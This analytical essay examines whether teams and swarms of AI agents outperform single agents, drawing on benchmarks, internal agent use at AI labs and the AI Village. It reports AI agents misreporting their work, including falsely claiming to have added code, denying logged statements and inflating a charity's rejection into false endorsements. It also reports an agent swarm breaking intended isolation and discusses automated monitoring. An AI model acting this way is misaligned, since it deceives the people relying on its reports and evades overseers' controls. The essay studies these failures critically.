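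Some small-scale evidence suggests that training a network to predict states gives it a better internal map without making it much better at getting around. Beckmann and colleagues tested a method by Teoh and colleagues in which a network learns to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token. On the Manhattan map, probes of this network found the correct next intersection for 94.8 percent of streets, compared with 81.9 percent for an ordinary network of the same size. The network trained this way also lost its place about half as often, but its success rate on detours was almost the same, at 78.5 percent compared with 77.5 percent.

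Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product builds symbolic world models, though he called his reaction very tentative. He thought the key unknown was how robust this ability is, and he expected plenty of problems on open-ended real-world tasks. He also complained that outsiders know little about how the system works.

Marcus has a good case that explicit representations help. His other claim, that language models fail to form and maintain them, now looks too strong for small, rule-bound worlds. ARC Prize agrees with him that the result has limits. It says Astra's performance doesn't amount to human-level general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and are far simpler than the real world.

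### After the perfect score

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that ARC Prize confirmed the model's score of 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3, but doesn't name the harness. With the Provider Adapter, that score would be only a tenth of a point better than before, but with the standard harness it would mean that the model no longer needs the adapter's extra help.

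The same article reports complaints that the new model interrupts long tasks with strange questions and sometimes gets stuck repeating steps. One would expect an agent that had lost track of what it had already done to repeat steps. But these are anecdotes, and vague instructions or a software fault could have the same effect. The model also failed to meet Epoch AI's standard for employees in the tests of real work described earlier, which at least shows that mastering small new worlds isn't enough to do a job.

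Repeating a task is a simple way to measure one kind of stability. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes a test in which models answer questions from real spreadsheets and reports. OpenAI says the new Astra answered 62.5 percent of the questions correctly on all five independent attempts. If every question were equally hard, Astra would have about a 91 percent chance of being right on each attempt. That would probably satisfy someone who asked once, but a firm that ran the same analysis every day would get a wrong answer every week or two.

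### What each side would now have to show

To support Amodei's side, agents need to perform well in environments that change while they are thinking. In ARC-AGI-3, the environment changes only when the agent acts. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) also tests agents on practical command-line tasks, where programs can keep running between the agent's actions. In a large workforce, most such changes would come from other copies. If one agent renames a file or changes a price, every copy that read the old version then has a slightly wrong model of the world.

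A convincing test would last for hundreds of steps and let other agents change the environment without announcing it. Researchers would periodically ask each agent to describe the current state and predict the effect of an action it hadn't tried, then compare the answers with the truth. This would show when an agent's model of the world became wrong and whether the agent corrected it, which a final score can't show. Running the test with and without the agent's notes would also show how much that model depended on them.

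Marcus needs a more specific prediction, because a prediction only that errors will appear somewhere would fit almost any imperfect record. He would have to name in advance a kind of task on which agents lose track of the situation even with their full history and the ability to write code, and later models would have to keep failing at it. He made a start at the end of 2024, when he and Miles Brundage bet on ten tasks for AI. In September he wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of them.

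To support LeCun's objection, his company would have to build a system that has learned mainly from video and interaction and plans better than a language model agent in an unfamiliar physical setting, such as a stranger's kitchen. For a fair comparison, the language model agent would need the same robot and cameras, and permission to write any program. If LeCun's system clearly planned better, Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would need a different kind of AI to run its laboratories.

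## Whether teams of agents outperform single agents: controlled tests

An agent with good notes and accurate information about its surroundings may still do worse when it works with other agents. Amodei expects copies to work together about as well as people do. Researchers have tested this by giving the same task to a single agent and to a team.

### What coordination costs

A team of agents has to do work that a single agent mostly avoids. It must divide the job before it starts. Every message between members then uses tokens and takes up context in the agent that reads it. At the end, the team must merge the results and catch any mistakes that one agent has passed to another.

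If each of n agents can talk to all the others, the number of channels between them is

n × (n − 1) / 2

Ten agents have 45 pairwise channels, and 1,000 agents have 499,500. If each of the 1,000 sent every other agent a 200-token update, each would receive about 200,000 tokens, enough to fill a typical context window before the agent did any work.

A hierarchy needs far fewer channels. If 1,000 workers report to one lead, they need only 1,000 channels, but the lead has to read every report. If each manager instead handles ten subordinates, the workers need 111 managers in three layers, and nobody reads more than ten reports at once. This loses detail, because a worker's discovery has to survive three summaries to reach the top, much like a fact in an agent's compacted history.

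In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) counted the turns of reasoning and response that single agents and small teams took per task. A single agent averaged 7.2 turns, a team with a lead averaged 27.7, and a team whose members also talked to each other directly averaged 44.3. On their fitted curve, turns rise roughly with the 1.7th power of team size, which would mean about 157 turns for ten agents.

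### Teams with more to spend

A team usually uses more computing than the single agent it is compared with, so a better result may come from the extra computing alone. In the best-known case, Anthropic's research system, a team with Claude Opus 4 as lead and the smaller Sonnet 4 as helpers beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2 percent in the company's internal tests, according to ZenML. But Anthropic's teams use nearly four times as many tokens as its single agents, and token use explained 80 percent of the variation in performance. The result shows that a team is one productive way to use more tokens, but not that a single agent given four times its usual number would have done worse.

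A simple way to use more computation with one model is to ask it the same question several times and take the most common answer. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), which presents a method for comparing teams with single agents fairly, uses an experiment by Choi and colleagues to show why this baseline matters. Averaged over 14 combinations of model and benchmark, a single attempt was right 67.0 percent of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5 percent, and a majority vote among the answers those agents gave before debating 74.7 percent. The debate improved on a single attempt, but it was less accurate than the vote and used more computation.

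A simple model explains how discussion can do harm. Suppose that in each round an agent with a wrong answer switches to the right one with probability a, and an agent with the right answer switches to a wrong one with probability b. The group's average accuracy then moves towards

a / (a + b)

If, in each round of discussion, 30 percent of the agents with a wrong answer switch to the right one and 10 percent of those with the right answer switch to a wrong one, accuracy moves towards 75 percent. A group that starts at 60 percent therefore improves, while one that starts at 80 percent gets worse. More accurate agents have less to gain from discussion, unless they are also less likely to abandon a right answer.

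Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also reviewed nine published studies, in which teams scored an average of 4.2 percentage points below single agents that had several attempts or a matched budget. This average probably understates how well teams do, because six of the nine studies were sceptical checks of earlier claims. The average gap was only 0.7 points in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026), which held the number of thinking tokens equal. A newer test, *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), gave both sides the same number of model calls. The team finished 1.5 points ahead, which could easily be chance, and it only tied when it had two to three times as much computing. With equal budgets, the usual result seems to be close to a tie.

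This is roughly what one would expect when all the agents see the same information, since a perfect reasoner could work out alone anything the others might tell it. Real models are not perfect reasoners, so discussion may still help them, as other kinds of extra thinking do. The case for a team is stronger if its members have different information, make different mistakes, or can check their answers against something outside the conversation, such as a test program.

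Giving agents different information helps only if they share it. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small, old model, a choice between four candidates. The facts they all saw favoured the wrong candidate, while the facts that favoured the right one were divided among the agents. After debating, the group was right 18.2 percent of the time, less often than by guessing. All five agents mentioned all of their private facts in only 6 percent of cases. One copy that saw everything was right 92.5 percent of the time and used a thirtieth of the tokens. Newer models would probably do much better in the debate, but there is little reason to split up evidence that fits easily in one agent's context window.

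### Which jobs divide well

Kim and colleagues made the broadest comparison under matched budgets. They ran nine models, alone and in four kinds of team, on six sets of tasks. The members of a team were mostly copies of one model. The table gives average success rates. Some of the lowest figures were calculated from percentage changes.

| Task | One agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
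|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 55% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | 21% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | 56% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% | 44.4% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | 17.0% |

The financial questions can be split into parts that agents work on at the same time. One agent can follow the news about a merger while another reads the company's official filings and a third studies its operations. Crafting an object in Minecraft takes a short sequence of steps. To make a stone wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, places six blocks and crafts the wall. A team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although both were available instantly, so only the third agent did useful work.

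Checking the members' work also helped. Teams that joined their members' answers together without comparing them came last on every set of tasks except the command-line ones. A lead that compared the members' work caught many contradictions and omissions. But more elaborate organisation introduced new mistakes. Misread messages and clashing assignments accounted for 1.8 percent of errors in teams with a lead, and 12.4 percent in teams that had both a lead and direct contact between members.

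Kim and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 percent of the time. The software tasks fit the rule well, but on the command-line tasks a single agent succeeded well under 45 percent of the time and teams still gained almost nothing. The statistical effect behind the rule also became uncertain once the researchers accounted for having only six sets of tasks. Their evidence on divisibility has a similar weakness, because only financial analysis showed a large gain.

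Another limit of the experiment is that its trials averaged only 4,800 tokens, less than 3 percent of a 200,000-token context window. Splitting a job across several windows can't help much when it fits easily into one. Carlini's compiler agents, by contrast, took in 2 billion tokens. Comparing agents at equal token budgets also leaves out speed, and an employer might gladly pay for twice the tokens to get a job done in half the time.

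### Two programmers, one program

Programming lies between the financial questions and Minecraft, because two people can write different features of a program at the same time but may need to change the same lines. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 tasks of this kind, built from real software projects. Each of two agents receives one feature, works on its own copy of the code and can message the other at any time. The researchers then merge the two sets of changes and run the tests for both features. For comparison, a single agent writes both features.

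Pairs of GPT-5 agents and pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded on about 25 percent of the tasks, roughly half the rate of one agent working alone. Each agent had its own limit of 100 actions, so a pair could take more actions in total than a single agent. On a smaller and easier set of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6 percent with two agents to 46.5 percent with three and 30.0 percent with four. Some of that drop may only reflect having more features to get right, but if each feature had the same independent chance of working, success would have fallen only to about 57 percent with three agents and 47 percent with four.

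The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, which reduced conflicting edits but did not measurably raise the success rate. Pairs that began with a plan had conflicts 29.4 percent of the time, compared with 51.5 percent for those that did not. In one case, the agents agreed exactly which lines each would edit but never discussed the values their code should use, so the merged program failed.

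Khatua and colleagues read 50 failures to find the causes. In 42 percent, an agent had heard its partner's plan but carried on as if the partner's code would not exist. In 32 percent, an agent failed to do what it had promised. One said it would add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that it had done so, but the check was missing from the merged program. The other 26 percent were communication failures, such as unanswered questions. An agent working on a separate copy of the code couldn't easily verify what its partner said, and the researchers suspect that training models to distrust unsupported claims makes this worse.

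Developers can change those conditions. In May, CooperBench (2026) reported a rerun with GPT-5.5 in which partners could also share code through git, the standard tool for combining programmers' changes. Pairs with no leader now succeeded on 51 percent of the tasks, compared with 56 percent for a single agent. When one agent led and the two shared a task list and a scratchpad, pairs succeeded on 61 percent.

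The shared notes seem to have mattered a lot. In a smaller test, teams with a lead agent passed 31 of 50 tasks with all their tools, 20 of 48 without the task list, and 15 of 46 without the scratchpad. Dropping the formal rules for reporting progress did no harm, since the lead had been spending turns reminding its partner to mark items as done.

The gain from having a lead is modest, and nobody recorded how many tokens the agents used, so the gain may come partly from the lead's extra work. The team was also slower, taking a median of 4 minutes and 23 seconds, against 3 minutes and 50 seconds for the single agent. The partner usually finished in just over two minutes, but the lead then needed about another two minutes to combine the two features and rerun the tests. By Amdahl's law, a second programmer can't make a job much faster if half the time goes into merging.

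A similar comparison with Claude Opus 4.6 suggests that organising a pair of agents mostly recovers the performance lost by using two agents instead of one. *Relic* (2026), which presents a way of organising agents as equals without a permanent lead, reports results for 47 of the CooperBench tasks. A single agent passed 26, an ordinary pair 13, and a pair organised by Relic 28. The improvement over the ordinary pair is large, but the two-task difference from the single agent could be luck.

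Teams therefore look most promising when the parts of a job can proceed separately, a change to one part seldom affects another, and somebody can easily check the combined result. Changes to two features in the same file often affect each other. A good set of tests partly makes up for this by letting the lead find out within seconds whether the merged program works, but nobody can test a merged business strategy that way.

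### What better models fix

The most widely used classification of team failures comes from Cemri and colleagues (2025). As *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) summarises it, they examined 1,642 records of teams built with seven software frameworks and identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives each group's share, apparently from an earlier edition based on just over 200 records:

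- **Design and instructions (42 percent).** An agent ignores part of its task or role, for example, or repeats steps it has already completed.
- **Misalignment between agents (37 percent).** One withholds information that another needs, or guesses when it should ask.
- **Checking (21 percent).** The team stops too early or approves a wrong result.

Agents working alone also have many of these failures, such as repeating steps and stopping too early. The classification therefore describes what goes wrong in teams, but only comparisons like those above can show whether teams do worse than single agents.

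Cemri and colleagues, quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), argued that better models would not be enough, because even organisations of sophisticated individuals can fail if their structure is flawed. Better models have removed some failures, though. *MASLab* (2025), which tested many team designs, found that wrongly formatted answers caused more than half of one design's failures on two of three benchmarks when it ran on a small model. Today's leading models rarely have trouble with formatting.

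The programming results are less clear. The penalty for working as equals shrank from about half with GPT-5 to five percentage points with GPT-5.5, but the agents had also gained git by then. Ordinary pairs of Claude Opus 4.6, a newer model than GPT-5, still succeeded only half as often as one agent. The remaining failures have also shifted to combining the code. In the May rerun, the agents could write both features well enough, but 87 percent of the led teams' failures involved merged code too broken for any tests to run.

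Tests in simulated physical settings show the same decline, though it is less steep. In *CoCoBench* (2026), where agents plan joint tasks from what they see, average success fell from 48.8 percent with two agents to 45.8 percent with three and 43.1 percent with four. Letting the agents talk made up for only part of what they lost by not sharing a view of the scene. A single agent avoids this loss because everything it knows is in one context window.

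On tasks that models already do well, a team has little left to improve. *DrugCoding* (2026), a programming agent for drug discovery, averaged 96.8 percent alone and 97.4 percent as a team across seven recent models. But the effect varied by model. With GPT-5.6 Sol, using a team cut the failure rate from 7.8 to 1.6 percent, while three of the other models did slightly worse in a team. Anyone deciding whether to use a team will probably have to test it with their particular model and task.

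### Training agents to work together

Most of the agents in these tests learned to work alone, and their developers then put them into teams. Developers have begun to train for teamwork directly. The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its model Kimi K2.5 to lead a swarm of helpers by trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) gives the lead's reward as

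reward = result + λ₁ × speedup from parallel work + λ₂ × helpers that finish

The speedup term encourages the lead to try dividing a job, which it might otherwise never learn to do. The last term discourages it from starting helpers that achieve nothing. If the two bonuses stayed in place, however, the lead could learn to split up jobs just to earn them. Moonshot therefore reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so that by the end the reward depended only on the result.

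This is a sensible design, but the company hasn't published enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the training or separate its effect from the model's other improvements. Smaller experiments give some independent support. In *CoRe-Code* (2026), training a planning agent by trial and error steadily increased the measured benefit of collaboration in three small models. These models started from a low level, so we can't infer from them how much a frontier model would gain.

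Some models already coordinate without being told to. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) gave agents a shared store for notes and a task they could complete only by coordinating. GPT-6 Astra coordinated in all 50 trials and Claude Sonnet 5 in 2 of 50. The small GPT-5 nano coordinated in 45 of 49 trials and the much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in none of 50, so general ability doesn't explain the difference. The models differed mostly in whether they wrote anything in the store.

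Developers could easily teach agents to write notes for each other, perhaps with just a line in the instructions. Training agents to keep their promises about code and to allow for work they can't see would be harder. Agents' lapses in these two areas caused nearly three quarters of the failures that Khatua and colleagues examined. Developers can at least reward success on such tasks automatically, because a program can merge the code and run the tests.

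## What agents deployed in large numbers have done

Most controlled tests used small teams of agents that worked for minutes. AI companies now run thousands of agents a day on their own research, in jobs that last for hours and produce results somebody needs. This use is closer to Amodei's "country of geniuses", but its results are harder to interpret because companies usually have no comparison group working without the agents, and the company that owns the agents often does the measuring.

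### Inside the AI companies

Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that in August 2026, around 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any given time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, based on figures that Anthropic published the following month. Running day and night, they would work as many hours as 126,000 full-time employees. That is a tenth of the number of AI researchers that Dean expected the leading company to run in early 2027, though he expected those researchers to think very fast. Most of the 30,000 were probably helping individual employees with separate jobs, and nothing in the figures suggests that they worked as one team.

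Anthropic also estimated how much of its AI research and development Claude does, using a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August, 26 percent of the work was at AL4, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent was at AL3 or above, so about two-thirds of all the work was at AL3, and none was at AL5.

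Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that Anthropic based the index on internal records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to do the rating. A model may overrate work done by another copy of itself, and a record of who did a task is weak evidence of how well they did it. Overrating alone can't explain the rise from 1 to 26 percent unless it became much worse in six months, but the exact level is uncertain.

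People directly oversee very little of what these agents do. An automatic monitor checks every action, usually within seconds and before the agent carries it out. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August and found that the monitor had blocked one in 47,000, or over 21,000 in the month. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of those reach a person. (If all the decisions came from the same 30,000 agents, each made one about every 80 seconds, so a "running" agent probably spends much of its time thinking or waiting.)

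In November, METR, an outside research group, published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that METR found human researchers remained in control and AI contributed largely as their research assistant, with "some signs" that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. This fits an index that places most work at AL3. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls, Outside Research Group* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but says the details could help others go faster.

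By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were working 3.1 hours for every hour of human work, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). In June they had still worked fewer hours than the people. The agents mostly wrote code and ran experiments, and rarely did high-level planning. More than half of the successful jobs that would take a person four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

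OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an update from November, estimates how often agents succeed on their own:

| Length of the job for a person | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents completed 79 percent of jobs that involved monitoring a training run but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code for running models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that people have to correct. If a project had five jobs, each with an independent 46 percent chance of success, an agent would complete all five without help only 2 percent of the time. An employee who spends weeks on a project has to do much better, or at least notice and fix the failures.

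The improvement since March is large, but OpenAI warns that part of it may come from changes in the jobs that researchers delegate. Researchers who have learned what agents do well will give them more of those jobs, which raises the success rate without any improvement in the model. Researchers who trust the agents more may also give them harder jobs, which would lower the success rate.

Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports that by October, OpenAI's researchers were each using an average of 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day, 11 times as many as in May. That is about 46 hours, or roughly two agents running around the clock, although two-thirds of the researchers ran four or more at once at busy times. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day, and the top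 tenth used at least $23,000. If these figures all cover the same people, the average was at least $3,200 a day, or about $70 per agent-hour, which is about what a software engineer costs. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than its list prices, but an agent working at the frontier isn't obviously cheap by the hour.

OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30 percent of its computing power. Taken literally, the first answer means that six people with the agents are worth about as much as ten without them. Each researcher's agents, which run for a total of 46 hours a day, would then add about as much as two-thirds of a colleague. This estimate is rough because the question was hypothetical and the researchers may have assumed they could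 fall back on older agents. Still, it is far below the five or six extra colleagues implied by counting the agents' hours as human working hours.

People also supplied most of the important ideas. Infobae reports that for GPT-6 Astra, the researchers who worked on *pretraining*, the first and longest stage of training, credited every central idea to a person. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex. One said his main idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. This resembles Wolf's country of good students, but one researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long.

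The agents have also led researchers at OpenAI to ask fewer questions on an internal help channel, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work*, and one team has reportedly ended its human-staffed support sessions. At Anthropic, human review of code has become the bottleneck, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

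### Large programs

Large groups of agents have produced their most impressive results in software, where agents are also most common. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* puts software engineering at nearly half of the tool calls agents make through Anthropic's public service.

Carlini's compiler shows how much the organiser's choice of tests matters. At first, each of his 16 agents could pick a different failing test and work on a separate part, because the C language has many features and test collections contain many small programs with known correct results. Then the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Compiling the kernel is effectively one enormous test, so every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. As a result, 16 agents were no more useful than one.

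Carlini solved this with GCC, an established compiler he could trust. He used GCC to compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the agents' compiler to compile the rest. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault had to involve the files compiled by the agents' compiler. With GCC as a reference, different agents could look for different bugs in different files, which divided a job that had seemed indivisible.

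Cursor, which makes a programming tool, had a similar experience when it ran agents for weeks at a time in early 2026. It first let them work as equals, using locks to stop two agents from changing the same thing at once. Agents held their locks for too long, and twenty of them got about as much done as two or three. They also tended to avoid difficult tasks. Cursor then had some agents plan and divide up the work, and others complete the assigned pieces without coordinating with each other. Hundreds of agents organised this way wrote over a million lines of code for a web browser in about a week.

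The work of building a browser divides fairly well among agents. One can write the part that reads a page's code while another writes the part that draws text, and public standards specify what each part should do. A finished browser is harder to check than a compiler, because a page can look slightly wrong in many ways. Programmers outside the company complained that the first published code would not compile. The count of a million lines measures how much code the agents wrote, not its quality, and the same browser in half as many lines would probably have been better.

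One engineer used about 50 agent workflows to port Bun, a program for running JavaScript, in 11 days. The job involved 535,496 lines of code, or nearly 49,000 a day. Reading them at one line per second would take more than 13 hours a day, so the engineer can't have checked them all carefully. A port needs line-by-line review less than most projects do, because it starts from a working program. Agents can translate different files separately, and the original shows what the new version should do with any given input. Tests can still miss rare inputs, and they don't show whether the new code will be easy to maintain.

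In all three projects, the organiser could divide the job and had some standard for judging the result, though the browser project's standard was the weakest. Much of engineering probably meets these conditions, but much less of management or politics does, and the best available evidence on those two is rather odd.

### The AI Village

The AI Village, run by the research initiative AI Digest, gives agents open-ended goals and lets the public watch. Kozobarich followed it as an outside observer. The Village began with four agents working two hours a day and now has 27 working eight hours a day. The agents are different models from several companies, and each has its own virtual computer. They share a group chat, email and documents. Goals last one to three weeks and have included opening merchandise stores and reducing global poverty.

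Each session starts with a prompt containing the goal, recent messages and the agent's memory file. After 40 actions, the agent decides what to add to the file, and it summarises the file when it gets too long. Within a session, an agent that notices a contradiction can often resolve it by checking its log. After several summaries, the file contains only a conclusion, without the doubts about it. An agent that finds a gap in its history may invent an explanation and carry on, and other agents can then repeat that explanation.

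Keeping more written records hasn't solved this. The agents write onboarding guides but don't point newcomers to them, and they record lessons that they later have to learn again. They can now search the Village's history, but they don't reliably use what it contains.

Agents also let plans grow out of control. When the agents could ask humans to do things in the physical world, one proposed an artwork visible from a satellite and another suggested a more practical scavenger hunt. Within five minutes, they had added time capsules on several continents, environmental sensors, a schedule across 24 time zones and an analytics dashboard, while praising each other's ideas. The project collapsed. Most of the additions made sense given the previous ones, since a hunt needs locations and the locations need to be recorded, but no agent asked whether the project was still worth doing.

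Kozobarich found the same pattern in an experiment by the political scientist Andy Hall, whose agents were supposed to write a constitution and then recommend policies under it. The constitution grew from 200 words to nearly 10,000, and the agents spent more time debating procedure than making policy. Agents can also stop too early. After repeated technical failures, Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept saying it would make progress, then quit 80 minutes before the end of the day.

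The most worrying failures occurred when agents treated agreement as evidence. In one game, agents secretly chosen as saboteurs had to slip references to eggs into a shared program. Sonnet 4.5 announced in the chat that it was a saboteur and then denied having said so. Another agent produced the timestamped logs, but Sonnet kept denying it, and by the end of the day the group doubted its own records. Another time, the agents spent a day searching for a document they had imagined. When humans told them it didn't exist, they decided the humans were misleading them. They saw in their logs that they had all looked for it and took this as a sign that it was real.

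Agents' false claims can also reach people outside the group. The agents built a website for checking whether people qualify for benefits, and offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite and probably automated rejection. The agents recorded this as a sign of the tool's value and exaggerated it as they repeated it, until they were telling other organisations that Heifer's teams used the tool to check more than 100 million people.

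These incidents show ways a group can go wrong even when each member's next step looks sensible, but not how common such failures are. The Village produces over 200 agent-hours of activity a day, so even rare mistakes would supply plenty of anecdotes, and Kozobarich chose memorable ones. There is also no comparison group of 27 people with the same vague goals, and human committees have produced some very long documents too. Kozobarich expects better models to fix some of the basic mistakes, but doesn't expect them to automatically make a better workplace.

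Some of the trouble comes from the agents' goals. When an agent is fixing a compiler, a failed test shows that it was wrong, even if other agents agree with it. The Village's agents often had no comparable check, so their only sign of progress was the other agents' approval.

### The July swarm

According to an August report by METR, summarised by Venkatesh Rao (2026), about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in July 2026, although the company had meant to keep them isolated. Commentators disagree about what the agents' behaviour means.

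Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, says in issue 471 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, that the incident made him worry much more that humans would lose a conflict with machines. He was struck by how the agents communicated and by their apparent selflessness. He quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who noted that agents often helped their "peers" or the "swarm" when this did nothing for their own tasks. Clark concludes that humans are "much worse than AI systems at coordinating". He also thinks humans are much slower, which would make the difference more serious.

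If Clark is right, Amodei is too cautious in expecting copies to work together only as well as people do.

Rao accuses observers of reading much more into the logs than the evidence supports. He compares them to Walter Mitty, the James Thurber character who turns everyday events into heroic adventures. His main example is Patel's essay *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*, which likens two of the agents to Philip of Macedon and Alexander the Great. Rao accepts that an agent used up its remaining computing budget on an experiment that could help only others. But he argues that calling this a sacrifice for its comrades assumes loyalty and mortality, which nobody observed. The agents may have learned from human writing that team members help each other, or they may have been playing a role that the situation suggested.

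The logs could mislead readers in this way. The agents called themselves a "collective" and used terms such as "owner", "veto" and "stop" to organise their work. But some of what they told one another was false. Many of them acted on a shared but mistaken theory about how the test would be graded. Like the Village's imaginary document, the theory spread because agents repeated it, but it had greater consequences because it guided the work of a large, well-coordinated organisation.

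The investigation had a similar problem, because METR had too much material for people to read in the time available and gave much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. METR warned that these agents would "often uncritically adopt the perspective" of the agents they were studying, and that the anecdotes they selected may have made the swarm look more impressive or better coordinated than it was. Rao's essay has a related weakness, since he wrote it with the help of AI.

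The neuroscientist Anil Seth objects to describing the agents as excited or frustrated. The security engineer Heidy Khlaaf argues that an attack shows an attacker's ability only relative to the target's defences, and that OpenAI had placed persistent agents with reduced safeguards in a badly secured environment. Both objections are reasonable, but neither explains why so many agents worked together. Rao thinks the agents clearly planned for themselves and fairly likely organised themselves to some extent, but he sees no evidence that they invented a new ultimate goal. METR judged that the collective reached some milestones that comparable agents would probably not have reached alone.

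That last judgement is the best evidence for Clark. It matters more than whether the agents felt any solidarity, because a workforce that shares useful discoveries is valuable to its owner, and possibly dangerous, whatever its members feel. But Clark's comparison with humans goes well beyond the evidence. No group of people faced the same situation, and people have often organised groups far larger than 1,200 for much longer. In controlled tests with equal budgets, teams of agents have usually done about as well as one agent. The swarm's job may have been easier to share, since one agent's discovery of a weakness immediately helps all the others, whereas two programmers' changes can break each other.

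Rao proposes an experiment that could settle part of the dispute. Researchers would secure the environment, give a large population of agents a safe place to share messages, and set them hard tasks that each agent could do alone. In different versions, they could tell the agents that the others were copies or competitors, or allow shared data but no conversation. If the agents organised themselves again, poor security would explain how the July swarm escaped but not why it formed. A version with no shared messages would show whether the organisation helped the agents with their tasks.

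## How much more many copies achieve than a few

The July swarm had about 1,200 members, but there was no swarm of 120 to compare it with, so the incident doesn't show how much an owner would gain from running ten times as many copies. The forecasts assume that output keeps growing with the number of copies. It could grow much more slowly if copies make the same mistakes, repeat each other's work, or run short of something other than intelligence, such as laboratory time.

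### Shared mistakes

Suppose a firm asks 1,000 copies to estimate the cost of a bridge and takes the average. If their errors are unrelated, most of them cancel out. If every copy forgets the price of steel, the average is as wrong as a single estimate. Statisticians measure this overlap with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 when errors are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. Averaging n equally good estimates is then as accurate as averaging this many independent ones:

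effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With 1,000 copies and a correlation (ρ) of 0.3, the effective number of independent copies is 3.3. Ten copies already give 2.7, and a million would still give only 3.3, because the effective number can't exceed 1/ρ. If the firm could reduce the correlation to 0.03, the same 1,000 copies would be equivalent to 32 independent ones.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, against 33 percent for random guesses among the wrong options. On a second set of questions, mostly with ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. More accurate models agreed more often on their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Part of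 the reason may be that the questions strong models still miss have an especially tempting wrong answer or a mistake in the answer key.

The 60 percent is not a value of ρ, but a third test gives something closer to one. In it, 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions. The gaps between the models' ratings and a human's had a correlation of about 0.65 between models. At that level, 20 models are equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges. The correlation probably overstates how much error the models share, because the researchers compared every model with the same human ratings, and any oddity in those ratings looks like a shared error. But these were different models, and the errors of copies with identical weights would presumably overlap more.

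Kim, Garg and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of its applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, only 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a language model picked at random, about 20 percent got no interview. Five or six firms choosing at random would have left out about the same share. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, in which case the firms were right to reject them.

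The evidence on open-ended writing is more disputed. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that language models give strikingly similar responses. In its best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time supposedly produced only two groups of answers. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined the answers and found no such split. They also object that the original work used answers to unrelated questions as its standard of comparison, which would make any two metaphors about time look alike. Some similarity remained under a stricter comparison, and Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the hivemind is real.

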